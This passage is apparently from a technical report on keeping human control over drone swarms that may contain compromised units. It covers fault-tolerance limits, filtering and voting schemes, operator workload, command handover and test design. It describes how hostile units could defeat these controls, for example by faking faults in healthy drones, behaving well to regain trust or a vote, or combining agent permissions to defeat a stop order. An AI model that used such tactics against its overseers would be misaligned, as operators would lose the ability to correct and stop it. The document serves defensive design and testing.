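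The chips cost about €3 each, and their programs are 106 and 145 lines long, short enough to inspect carefully. Gandhi and colleagues fitted them to a wheeled robot and tested the whole method in simulation. The method doesn't work for control software that can respond differently to the same inputs, as many language models do. It also wouldn't catch a drone that responded correctly to a counterfeit navigation signal, because the replay would contain the same false signal and produce the same outputs.

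Distance is the main difficulty for the twelve drones. A healthy drone that stays out of radio range too long gets no approvals and goes into safe mode, so terrain can cause a false isolation. Gandhi and colleagues expect robots to have enough neighbours nearby, and cite nearly perfect radio contact within 20 metres in an outdoor flock. Surveillance drones may be kilometres apart, so their approvals would have to last longer, which would give a hostile drone more time to do harm. Safe mode would also have to make the drones return or land under control, because cutting the motors would make them fall.

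### Tolerating hostile units without identifying them

A group can often make sound decisions while some of its members are hostile, even if nobody knows which ones. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982, with their puzzle of the Byzantine generals, that loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors. They assumed that every message arrives unaltered and that recipients know who sent each message and can tell when one is missing.

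They also showed that agreement is possible with any number of traitors if nobody can forge a signed message. But this depends on messages arriving within a known time, which a drone network can't guarantee. Pacheco and colleagues give similar limits for the blockchain, or shared tamper-resistant record, that their robots maintained. It tolerates faults in just under half of its members if they are perfectly synchronised, but in only a third if they are not.

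The one-third limit follows from counting replies. Suppose a group has n units, f of them hostile. The group can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the hostile units may never answer. But the missing replies might belong to healthy units behind a ridge, and then all f hostile units are among those that answered.

Suppose one set of n − f units supports flying north and another set of the same size supports flying south. The two sets share at least n − 2f units. If all the shared units are hostile, they may have told each side what it wanted to hear. At least one shared unit must therefore be healthy:

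n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

A group therefore needs at least ten drones to tolerate three hostile ones. In a group of ten, seven must agree, and any two sets of seven share at least four drones, at least one of which must be healthy. In a group of nine, the group can wait for only six to agree, and two sets of six may share just three drones, which could be the three hostile ones.

### What false isolation costs

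The twelve drones can tolerate three hostile members, with two drones more than the minimum of ten. False isolations use up this margin.

| Drones isolated | Drones left | Hostile drones left | Hostile drones the group can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Two healthy | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Three healthy | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Three healthy, one hostile | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Three hostile | 9 | 0 | 2 |

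After three false isolations, the same three hostile drones exceed the limit. An adversary might therefore defeat the group more easily by faking faults in healthy drones than by capturing a fourth.

An operator can also use the table to estimate how sure to be before isolating a drone. The limit requires at least 2f + 1 healthy drones when f are hostile. With three hostile drones, the group needs seven healthy ones and has nine, so it can spare two. Isolating a healthy drone reduces that spare number by one, while isolating a hostile one raises it by two because the group then needs two fewer healthy drones. On average, isolation increases the spare number only if more than a third of the isolated drones are hostile.

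In the earlier example of a quiet mission, a single failed probe was genuine 31% of the time, slightly below the one-third threshold for isolating a drone. Two failures in a set of three were genuine 89% of the time, well above that threshold. The real threshold is somewhat higher than a third, because each isolated drone also leaves a sector for others to cover.

While the number of faulty drones is within the group's limit, the group can reach sound agreements without isolating any of them. The operator can therefore take time to decide what to do about a drone that may only be sending bad reports. A quick decision matters more if the drone could hit something or is passing the group's messages to an adversary.

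### Filtering extreme values

Drones often need to agree only approximately, for example on wind speed. In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues published a filtering rule for this, known as W-MSR. Each unit discards up to F of its neighbours' highest values above its own and up to F of their lowest values below it, then averages the rest. F is the number of hostile units the designer wants the network to withstand.

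Suppose F is 3 and drone 4 has measured a wind of 9 metres per second. Its neighbours report 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 30, 30 and 30. A plain average, including drone 4's own value, is 15.5. With the filter, drone 4 discards the three 30s and the two 8s, and averages the rest to get 9.8. Hostile drones could still shift the result by reporting plausible numbers, but they couldn't push it outside the range of the healthy drones' values.

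This protection requires many links. According to *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), the filter needs a (2F + 1)-connected network in the worst case, meaning one that stays connected after losing any 2F units. F is the number of hostile units the designer planned for, so the requirement stays the same even if there are none. For F = 3, each of the twelve drones needs at least seven neighbours, and the group needs at least 42 of the 66 possible links. A hierarchy in which each follower communicates only with its leader has far too few links.

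The paper instead proposes a shared blocklist. A robot that observes misbehaviour signs an accusation, and the others pass it on. If healthy robots accuse only robots that misbehaved, every accusation involves at least one bad robot, either the accused or a lying accuser. Each robot forms the blocklist by running the same matching algorithm, which selects accusations so that no robot appears in more than one. If both robots in each selected pair go on the list, three hostile robots can cause at most three healthy ones to be blocked.

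The blocklist needs only an (F + 1)-connected network, so four neighbours per drone might be enough. It also lets the group learn from a single observer. With the filter, the group needs at least F + 1 cooperative observers in the worst case to learn something new, so if only drone 3 had measured a sudden gust, the others could discard its reading as extreme. But the blocklist works only if healthy drones never accuse others falsely, and the fault-detection experiments described earlier show how hard that is.

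### Lowering a robot's influence

The group can also keep a doubtful member and give its reports less weight. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a test of an early version of this approach on up to 24 small wheeled robots. The robots had to estimate how much of a chequered floor was white, which was 25%. Each robot paid tokens to submit an estimate and earned tokens if it was close enough to the group's average. Robots that kept submitting bad estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

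With nine bad robots out of 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Nine is more than a third of the group, but the result doesn't contradict the one-third limit, because the robots needed only an approximate answer and the bad ones didn't disguise their false reports. In the trials with physical robots, the bad robots always reported 0% white. The system also penalised some healthy robots. In one simulated run, two of the 18 sent poor estimates early on and earned far fewer tokens than the others.

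Later simulations of the same method in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) showed how hostile robots could exploit it. The system accepted only estimates within 10 percentage points of the current average, so hostile robots lowered the average by always reporting 9 points below it. When half of an eight-robot swarm was hostile from the start, the average fell towards zero, and the system then rejected correct estimates from healthy newcomers.

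Detection methods sometimes flag healthy robots as faulty, so Pacheco and colleagues advise against blocking every robot that appears faulty. In the reputation system they tested in their 2025 Swarm Oracle experiment, a robot that has lost voting weight can regain it through useful work.

The recovery tests were 400 long simulations with four attackers among twelve robots, one more than the strict limit allows. The attackers took over in five runs and ended with more than 60% of the voting weight, because a system that rewards the majority also rewards attackers once they control it. In the other runs, the attackers generally lost influence, though not when they only abstained and robots earned no new voting weight for taking part. After about five agreements, the average time to reach one had fallen from 6 minutes to 3.7, and the number of reports needed from 22 to 13.

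Reputation was less effective against physical interference. Attackers that blocked other robots' paths and views lost influence more slowly than those that only sent false reports. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that robots could agree on which members are attacking physically and expel them permanently.

### Letting robots vote members out

Zakir and colleagues tested exclusion by vote. Their simulated swarms started with twelve robots and did the same floor-estimation task. A vote began once at least half of the swarm, and at least five robots, had proposed a removal. Each eligible robot then submitted a list of suspects, and the system removed any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists and received at least five votes. Voting alone took at least 75 seconds at the standard setting.

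New robots joined after each removal, and the researchers varied how soon the newcomers could vote. In the hardest test, all twelve original robots were healthy and every newcomer was hostile. When newcomers could vote after submitting one valid estimate, the hostile share of the swarm reached 100%, which implies that the swarm had voted out all twelve healthy robots. When newcomers had to submit ten valid estimates first, the hostile share peaked at 80% and fell below a third by the end.

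Zakir and colleagues use charts, without exact figures, to show what share of healthy robots the swarm removed. In all three experiments, the swarm removed fewer healthy robots when newcomers had to wait longer to vote. But it still removed a high share of them in the test where half of the newcomers were hostile, especially when the hostile ones tried to avoid detection. One reason is that the robots treated three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, so healthy robots looked suspicious as they converged on the right answer.

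False removals could also disable the voting system. Only the original robots could add entries to the shared record, so when too many of them were gone, the record stalled and no more robots could be removed. The researchers also ran one demonstration in each of four settings, starting with eight physical robots, and the swarm's size changed broadly as it had in the simulations.

A military group wouldn't normally admit strangers mid-mission, so the flood of hostile newcomers is unrealistic. The voting results are still a reason to treat a vote by drones as advice to the operator. Zakir and colleagues suggest that people could set the voting rules and keep the right to pause or review a decision.

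When a drone's reports are doubtful, reducing its influence on the group is usually the better first response. This does little damage if the suspicion is wrong, and the drone can regain its influence. But it takes time to work, and the drone keeps the group's keys and full use of its motors. If there is good evidence that an adversary controls the drone, the operator should exclude it from the group and keep only its individual link for recall.

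### When the group splits in two

A ridge, jamming or the loss of a relay can divide a group into parts that can't communicate with each other. Each part may classify the other as failed. If both keep full authority, they may send drones into the same airspace, use the same irreversibility budget twice, and isolate each other's members. If both also change their keys, they won't be able to communicate even when the radio link returns.

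When the group splits, authority for anything hard to undo should stay with the part that the operator can reach, even if it is smaller. The other part should limit itself to reversible actions and then switch to its default behavior for lost contact. Permissions that expire make this happen automatically, but only after they run out. If permissions last three minutes, the operator should wait three minutes before giving the reachable part any authority that the other part may still hold.

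A backup console complicates this because two people may each reach a different part of the group. The commander needs to decide before launch which console takes precedence. The other console should take over only after the first console's permissions have expired, or on the commander's order.

The software also needs a rule for decisions that the drones make among themselves, such as how to divide up sectors. A simple majority isn't safe if hostile drones can communicate with both parts of a split group. Suppose the nine healthy drones split into five and four, and the three hostile ones claim to belong to both parts. One part then counts eight members and the other seven, so both appear to have a majority of the twelve. Requiring eight members prevents this, because the two counts can't add up to more than 15. However, after an even split into six and six, neither part can make such decisions.

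A split can also put part of the group over the one-third limit without any new attack. If one part has seven drones, including all three hostile ones, it has one more hostile drone than it can tolerate.

When the group of robots in Zakir and colleagues' system splits, each part adds to its own copy of the shared record. When the parts meet again, they keep the copy with the higher score, which depends on how many entries it has gained and whether robots added them in turn. This is reasonable for estimates of a floor pattern. It wouldn't be enough for drones that act on their decisions, because deleting the record of a report already sent to headquarters doesn't withdraw the report.

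Parts of a fleet that separate should compare positions before they merge again. *A Re-Keying Game for Encrypted Multi-Agent Control under Persistent Threats* models a detachment that leaves the fleet and later returns. If false data shifts every member of the detachment by the same distance, they can't detect the error by measuring their positions relative to one another. The largest hidden shift in the model was 0.34 metres in one network layout and 0.85 metres in another. Measurements between the detachment and the rest of the fleet during the last minute before merging reduced these to 0.027 and 0.053 metres.

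### Recovering, disabling or readmitting a unit

Sahoo suggests contacting a severed unit directly, retrieving it or ordering it to shut down. For a surveillance drone, the operator would normally try a recall first and then an order to land at a safe site. Disabling the drone in the air could injure someone below, and an adversary may obtain its keys if it comes down on hostile ground. The commander decides whether to disable it, and must weigh these risks against the harm it could do if it keeps flying.

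A drone that regains contact shouldn't automatically get its old place in the group back. If it was only behind a ridge and reappears where its default behaviour should have taken it, a few probes and a position check by a neighbour may be enough. If it accepted false data, the operator can use what Sahoo calls a full reset, which restores all the drone's information about its surroundings to a verified baseline. After a software fault or possible tampering, the drone needs approved software, a new attestation and new keys. If an adversary may have had physical access to it, it should stay out of the group for the rest of the mission.

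Zakir and colleagues' results support a trial period before a returning drone can vote. During this period, the drone could fly and send reports, which the others would check but not rely on. Ten successful checks at five-minute intervals would take 50 minutes, a large part of a two-hour mission, so full readmission will often have to wait until the next mission. A hostile drone could still behave well until it regained its vote. Zakir and colleagues recommend judging a robot on its whole history, not just its recent conduct, which makes this tactic harder but doesn't rule it out.

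The operator announces readmission with a new version of the member list. Drones that miss the update will keep ignoring the returning drone's reports. This is safe for a while, but they must still keep their distance from it in the air. How long a group takes to recover fully is not yet well understood, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists recovery time among the subjects that still need research.

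## How many units and alarms an operator can handle

Every check, isolation and readmission takes some of the operator's time. Commanding a healthy group takes little, because one order to leave the northern sector works for twelve drones or for a hundred. Faults usually need individual attention. If drone 7 reports a wrong position and drone 9 ignores an order, the operator has to investigate each case separately, so one person may manage a group easily until several of its members go wrong. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that summary displays such as heat maps can reduce workload, but operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults.

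### Neglect time and interaction time

Two measures help to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. *Neglect time* is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator must then spend on it to restore its performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two into the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

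share = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Dividing 1 by this share gives the *fan-out*, the number of identical robots one person can handle. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write the same quantity as

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Suppose a healthy drone can work alone for 330 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. It takes up 30/360, or one-twelfth, of the operator's time, so twelve drones keep the operator fully busy. Now the operator begins to suspect drone 7, leaves it alone for only 120 seconds at a time, and spends 90 seconds on each check. Drone 7 now needs 90/210, or 43%, of the operator's time, about as much as five healthy drones. The other eleven still need 92%, so the total is 135%, which is more than one operator can handle.

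The formula is only a rough guide. Crandall and colleagues assume that the robots work independently, but when drones divide tasks among themselves, the failure of one can create extra work for the operator. An operator who turns to a different robot also needs a moment to catch up with what it is doing. Olsen and Goodrich add that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time even if the robot works as well as before. However, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest manageable team is never smaller than the fan-out and can be larger, depending partly on the order in which the operator attends to the robots.

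Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, compared such an estimate with what operators noticed. Six experienced drone pilots wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. During each seven-minute session, the researchers paused the simulation three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
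|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Reported workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The estimated fan-out was 10.6, but the pilots had already lost much of their awareness of individual drones at ten. Their awareness of the mission's progress hardly changed, so an operator may know how the mission is going without knowing which drones are in trouble. The drop in output at 15 drones is less worrying than it looks because the drones were running out of work, having together covered about 480 of the 532 available points. The figures are approximate because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound because radio delays and greater risks would require more attention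 in real flights.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested large groups of small ground and air vehicles at military training sites built like towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured operators' workload at the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

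The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that the commander could launch in stages. During the mission, the commander could add orders, such as surveying a building, and let software choose suitable nearby vehicles. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander, like a quarterback, selects a play and makes small adjustments. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, designed for one operator to command more than 150 vehicles.

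Two commanders provided workload data over twelve shifts, mostly taking turns. In one shift, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles from a group of 91 physical and 30 simulated ones. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and other sensors recorded speech and background noise. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Scores of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) reached that level, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours.

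The overload came in bursts. When important visitors were watching, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible and had to deal with many that blocked each other. About 16% of the estimates in that period showed overload. The longest continuous overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the mobile network was failing and the commander was trying to send orders to only 30 simulated vehicles. Within half an hour, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the estimates stayed mostly normal. In this case, the network failure added more to the commander's workload than tripling the number of vehicles did.

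Later in that shift, some of the real drones began falling out of the sky, probably because of strong wind. The commander's display had stopped updating, and colleagues were asking for the drones to be recalled. During another network problem, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind", one commander said. Both commanders also found it hard to select individual vehicles, which an operator has to do when only some drones need a new order.

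The 3% figure might not hold for ordinary operators. Both commanders had worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system. The researchers couldn't measure visual workload under the headset, so they estimated it using a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter often failed, and stress probably inflated some estimates. Other people also helped the commander by changing batteries, watching for safety problems and relaying messages.

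The trial's only opponents were coded tags, some with radio beacons, that could "neutralise" a vehicle. A neutralised vehicle stopped its task and went to a simulated medic or back to the launch area. It didn't send false reports or resist recall. The trial therefore shows that a highly trained person can direct about a hundred mostly cooperative vehicles, even when many drop out, but it didn't test control of a group with hostile members.

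### Noticing a faulty drone

People sometimes catch errors that robots miss. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a fleet for exploring tunnels and caves that its designers expected to need very little supervision. At the first field event, the human supervisor noticed that robots sometimes misreported an object's type or location. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

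In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms* (Bullock, Noyes and colleagues, 2023), participants watched a simulated search-and-rescue swarm and found it difficult both to detect when its behaviour got worse and to decide whether faulty or malicious robots were responsible. Those who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate, so giving operators more ways to intervene may not help without training in what to look for.

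The size of the group can also change suddenly when drones fail or return. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it compared with clips where the number had stayed the same. After small decreases, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had been that low all along.

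A console can report a missing drone automatically, so the experiment tests attention more than fault detection. It is still a reason for caution when a group that split in two rejoins. The operator's display might jump from six drones to twelve just when some of the returning ones need checking. Bringing them back in pairs would be easier to follow, if they have enough battery to wait.

### Misplaced trust

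Operators decide which drones to check partly by how trustworthy each one seems. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), simulated people trusted their robots most in the scenario where the robots were unreliable. Their trust averaged 73, although only 33% of tasks succeeded. The simulation shows how over-trust could develop under the model's rules, but it doesn't measure how often real people over-trust robots.

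People can quickly regain trust in a robot after it fails. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Successes after a failure restored the robot's perceived reliability. Renewed trust is reasonable if the robot merely slipped, but a hostile drone could regain it by behaving well for a few minutes. The console should therefore keep earlier failures visible beside recent successes.

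Too little trust also causes problems. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone lowers trust in the others. The operator then checks healthy drones more often, which shortens those drones' neglect times. Experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that training can limit the effect.

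Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance, Workload*, found that the effects on operators depended on how frequent and serious the failures were. They suggest building operators' trust in the automation, partly to reduce workload. This is good advice only when the automation is reliable enough to justify that trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes surveying team members before a mission to find both over-trust and under-trust. Commanders could compare the answers with each drone's fault record and use the briefing to correct either error.

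### Eight alarms at once

Suppose eight of the twelve drones raise alarms together, and the operator needs 90 seconds for each. The last drone waits while the operator deals with seven others:

7 × 90 = 630 seconds, or 10.5 minutes

In that time, a drone at 20 metres per second flies 12.6 kilometres. The same eight alarms spread evenly over two hours would take up only 10% of the operator's time and cause no queue. A shared fault may therefore overwhelm an operator who copes well with occasional false alarms, as happened to Waymo's remote staff when many robotaxis sent help requests at once.

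The table applies five remedies to this queue, with illustrative numbers.

| Remedy | Longest wait | Distance flown while waiting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 minutes | 12.6 km | |
| Group six alarms that share a cause and spend three minutes on them together | 4.5 minutes | 5.4 km | A hostile drone may be among the six |
| Rank alarms by possible harm | 10.5 minutes | 12.6 km, but by the least dangerous drone | The ranking may rely on false data |
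| Hold each drone automatically after 10 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 0.2 km | A hostile drone may not hold |
| Add a second operator after three minutes | 6 minutes | 7.2 km | The two may give conflicting orders |
| Let software handle five of the eight | 3 minutes | 3.6 km | The software may dismiss a real problem |

Automatic holds should come first, because they take effect before anyone has looked at the alarm. In FleetScape, while the pilot flies one drone by hand, the others can hold position or return home by themselves if they have a critical problem. But a hold only gives the operator more time, and a drone low on battery may have to start for home before the operator reaches its alarm. Fixed-wing drones can't hover, so they need enough space to circle.

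Grouping alarms works well when they have a common cause, such as a lost relay. Pilots in the FleetScape study also suggested grouping the drones, for instance by the building they were inspecting. After fixing a shared fault, the operator should still probe every drone in the group.

Ranking makes the least urgent drones wait longest, though it doesn't shorten the queue. Xu and colleagues suggest giving priority to combinations of problems, such as a low battery and a lost navigation signal. A ranking by harm should use facts a drone can't falsify, such as its payload at launch and its position as measured by neighbouring drones.

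Dealing with quick cases first would reduce the average wait. If four alarms take 30 seconds each and four take 150 seconds, the average wait is 3 minutes 15 seconds with the short ones first and 7 minutes 15 seconds with the long ones first. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the robots covered ground much faster under a better rule for which one to serve next than under first come, first served. In a damaged group, though, the most dangerous drone may also take the longest to deal with, so the operator should put the quickest first only among equally dangerous drones.

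A second operator helps only when the work is clearly divided. In the last OFFSET shift, both commanders directed the vehicles at once, one in the west of the training site and the other in the east. One, whose workload estimates never reached overload, felt that sharing the job lowered the workload. The other felt that it raised the workload, because they had to talk more and it was hard to tell whose orders had caused events near the boundary. A second operator on call also needs time to understand the situation, so the table assumes three minutes before that person can help.

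### When the software that sorts alarms is wrong

The last remedy adds another component that can fail or come under hostile influence. If the software relies on the same false data as the drones, it may close the alarms that would have exposed the problem. The operator would then see a short list and have no reason to look further. Suppose the software wrongly dismisses 5% of genuine alarms. If three drones are compromised and each raises one alarm, the chance that the software dismisses at least one is about 14%, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). If the errors share a cause, the software might dismiss all three.

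In OFFSET, automation created work for a commander. During early shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the software that assigned tasks did not keep the two apart. A commander once had to pick out simulated drones by hand in the launch area, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. This was one of the times the commander felt overloaded. An operator whose alarm-sorting software turned out to be unreliable would likewise have to take over its work when the workload was already high.

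An overloaded person also misses alarms, so the software should be compared with a tired operator who has eight alarms waiting. That comparison justifies using the software, but not giving it unlimited authority. It could collect evidence, suggest a common cause and place mild restrictions on a drone, while only a person could close an alarm or lift a restriction. A mistake by the software would then usually reduce the group's work without hiding a dangerous drone. But because the operator would still have to close every alarm, the queue would shrink less than you would expect from the table.

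The software could close and record routine alarms itself, such as a single missed signal followed by normal contact. A second person could review a random sample, and the team could insert test alarms with known answers. Checking one closed alarm in ten finds a frequent error fairly soon but will usually miss a rare one. Alarms about armed drones, or drones near people, should always go to a person.

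Even with these limits, hostile or faulty software could restrict healthy drones until the group was useless. The operator therefore needs a way to switch the software off and return to a plain list of alarms, while the drones' automatic holds keep working.

### Handing over command

The operator can also fail or be compromised. An operator who has lost contact can't send orders. If someone coerces the operator or an intruder takes over the console, the units can receive harmful orders with valid signatures.

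The commander should name at least one deputy before launch, with a separate console and radio link. During OFFSET, a hardware failure at one commander's station forced another to take over a few minutes into a shift, though both already knew the system well. A deputy who has been following the mission can take over sooner than one who has to learn which drones are restricted, how much irreversibility budget remains and which alarms are still open.

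To make a verified transfer, the commander could sign an order that names the new console and carries a higher number than the previous transfer. Each drone would check the signature, confirm the change and from then on reject orders from the old console. The deputy would then probe the drones and compare their replies with the list of members. A drone that missed the transfer may still accept orders from the old console, so the deputy should treat it as outside the group's control until it confirms the change or its old permissions expire. If the old operator has only lost contact, the group can wait in a restricted state meanwhile. If the operator may be compromised, the other drones should also keep clear of any drone that hasn't confirmed.

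*Two-person approval* limits what one compromised operator can do before anyone notices. Any one authorised person should be able to stop or restrict the group, but lifting a serious restriction, changing the member list or authorising a hard-to-undo action could require approval from two of three people: the operator, the deputy and the commander. One compromised person can't approve these actions alone, and if one person is cut off, the other two can still approve them. If one is compromised and another is cut off, the third can only stop or restrict the group, which is the safer way to fail.

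The same rule should apply to replacing the operator. If a deputy could take full command alone, an adversary would only need to compromise the deputy. The deputy should be able to suspend the operator's authority and put the drones into their safe state, but should need the commander's signature to give them a new task. A compromised deputy could still end a mission by putting the drones into their safe state, so the commander also needs a way to remove the deputy.

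Requiring a second approval adds delay, which could cause a missed response even when both people agree. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, approval after 20 seconds was already too late. A second approval also offers little protection if both people rely on the same false display. The second person should check an independent source, such as another console's link or a camera on a drone that isn't under suspicion.

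The records need to show who gave each order. When the two OFFSET commanders worked together, the log did not show which of them had issued each order, and neither could see the other's orders until the system had sent them. This was inconvenient for two trusted colleagues in the same room, but if an operator were compromised, it could prevent the deputy from working out which orders to cancel.

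## Testing collective control and reviewing incidents

A procedure for replacing the operator or isolating a drone can look sound and still fail the first time anyone needs it. Tests can expose the weakness in advance, but only if they check a specific requirement. "The operator keeps control" is too vague because nearly any outcome short of disaster would satisfy it.

### A claim that can fail

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, list six things a testable claim about control must specify. They write about civilian authorities that need to stop computing jobs on systems run by software agents, but the same six work for drones. The table applies them, with illustrative numbers, to the rescue helicopter that needs to cross the northern sector in five minutes.

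| Part | Claim for the twelve drones |
|---|---|
| Order | Leave the northern sector and stay out |
| Units | Every drone that is working properly |
| Deadline | Four minutes after the operator first sends the order |
| Duration | 20 minutes |
| Failures | Any one to three drones silent, malfunctioning, misinformed or hostile, plus up to two minutes of jamming |
| Evidence | Tracks from a ground radar that uses no data from the drones |

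A trial fails if a working drone is still in the sector after four minutes, or if one returns after fifteen minutes because the allocation software has auctioned the sector again. It also fails if the radar loses track of a drone, because nobody can then show where it was.

The deadline has to be physically possible to meet. If the sector is 2 km wide, a drone in the middle needs 67 seconds to reach the edge at 15 metres per second. Two minutes of jamming leave the operator 53 seconds to notice that the order didn't get through and resend it.

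Nobody can promise that a hostile drone will leave, so this claim doesn't guarantee an empty sector. The helicopter pilot also needs a second claim, that within the same four minutes the console will list every drone that may still be inside.

Sahoo and Shenk treat each set of failures as a whole, because a system may survive two failures separately but not together. The group might cope with three hostile drones, or with jamming when all twelve drones are healthy, but fail when both happen at once. They also don't count a backup as independent if it shares a login system, power supply or staff with whatever it is meant to check. By that standard, the radar tracks would not count as independent evidence if they reached the testers through the operator's console.

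### Why certifying each drone is not enough

To be certified under Sahoo's framework for military AI agents, an individual agent must make at least 90% of the intended change after a large correction, such as an order to abort, and at least 60% after a moderate one. These thresholds are too lenient for an order to leave an area, because a drone that starts a kilometre from the edge could stop 100 metres short of it and still pass.

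A stricter pass mark would not solve the larger problem, which is that twelve drones can each obey perfectly and still keep the northern sector occupied, as the helicopter example showed. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government on agents built on language models, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents, and they list evaluating several agents together as a research gap. Sahoo and Shenk worked through a model of five software agents by hand and found that permissions that are safe individually can together defeat a stop order. Whoever approves the twelve drones' permissions therefore has to review the full set of permissions together, and do so again whenever someone adds one.

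A certificate also describes only how the agent behaved on the day of the test. Sahoo gives the hypothetical case of an agent that makes 95% of the intended change before deployment but only 40% after working with false data for hours. A short test on clean data would miss this decline.

### A test programme

Sahoo wants the agency that buys a group to compromise part of it deliberately before accepting it, and leaves the standard for passing to regulators. For the twelve drones, a test director could draw the conditions of each trial by lot:

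- how many drones are compromised, from none to three, and in which of the four ways
- which drones they are, including leaders, relays and any drone with the only sensor of its kind
- when the trouble starts, such as during take-off, while drones are handing over tasks, or just before low batteries force them home
- whether jamming begins before, during or after the operator's order
- what else the operator has to deal with, such as radio calls or eight alarms at once.

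The "hostile" drones would run modified software, and a safety pilot could cut them off through a separate link. The operator should not know whether anything is wrong in a given trial. Operators should also be people who didn't help build the system, unlike the two commanders in DARPA's OFFSET trials.

If the group includes agents that take orders in ordinary language, testers also need to check how those agents interpret them. In Sahoo's method, operators phrase orders as they normally would and write down exactly what they mean. A second team then adds false reports or false sensor data, and evaluators compare what the agent does with what the operators meant.

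Three results matter most.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to regain control | Time from the order until every working drone obeys and goes on obeying | An average can hide rare, very long delays |
| False isolations | Working drones that the operator or software isolates, including in trials with no compromised drone | An operator who never isolates anything gets a perfect score |
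| Limits breached | Every breach of a limit on area, time, actions or the group's total | A misinformed drone's own log may show no breach |

If the operator regains control within one minute in 19 trials but takes 20 minutes in another, the average is under two minutes, even though one trial missed a four-minute deadline by 16 minutes. Testers should report trials in which the operator never regains control separately as failures, because these have no recovery time to include in the average. They should also count the hostile drones that stayed in the group, because an operator can avoid false isolations by isolating nothing.

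### How many trials are enough

With one, two or three compromised drones out of twelve, the number of possible combinations is

12 + 66 + 220 = 298

Three hundred trials would therefore be enough to try each combination once. They would support only a modest claim about reliability, though. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

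A test with no failures thus shows, with about 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If the testers allow for one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same claim. They have to choose the number of trials in advance, because otherwise they could keep testing until the results supported the claim.

Even a true failure rate of 1% might be too high against an adversary. If three of the 298 combinations failed every time and the rest never did, the average failure rate would be about 1%, but an adversary who discovered one of the three would succeed on every attempt. If only one combination always failed, 300 random trials would have a 36% chance of missing it, while testing all 298 combinations would be certain to find it. Testers need random trials to estimate how often the group fails and systematic trials to look for its worst case.

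If each compromised drone can be silent, malfunctioning, misinformed or hostile, the number of combinations rises from 298 to 15,184, even without varying the timing. Testing each one in a two-hour flight would take about three and a half years of continuous flying.

The trials also have to be independent, which 300 flights with one software version, one operator and a week of calm weather are not. An operator who has practised on 200 compromised groups will probably do better than one who has never seen any. A software update may invalidate all the results. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill Senator Schiff introduced in June, would require the Pentagon to monitor AI-based weapons continuously for changes that make new tests necessary.

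### What simulation can replace

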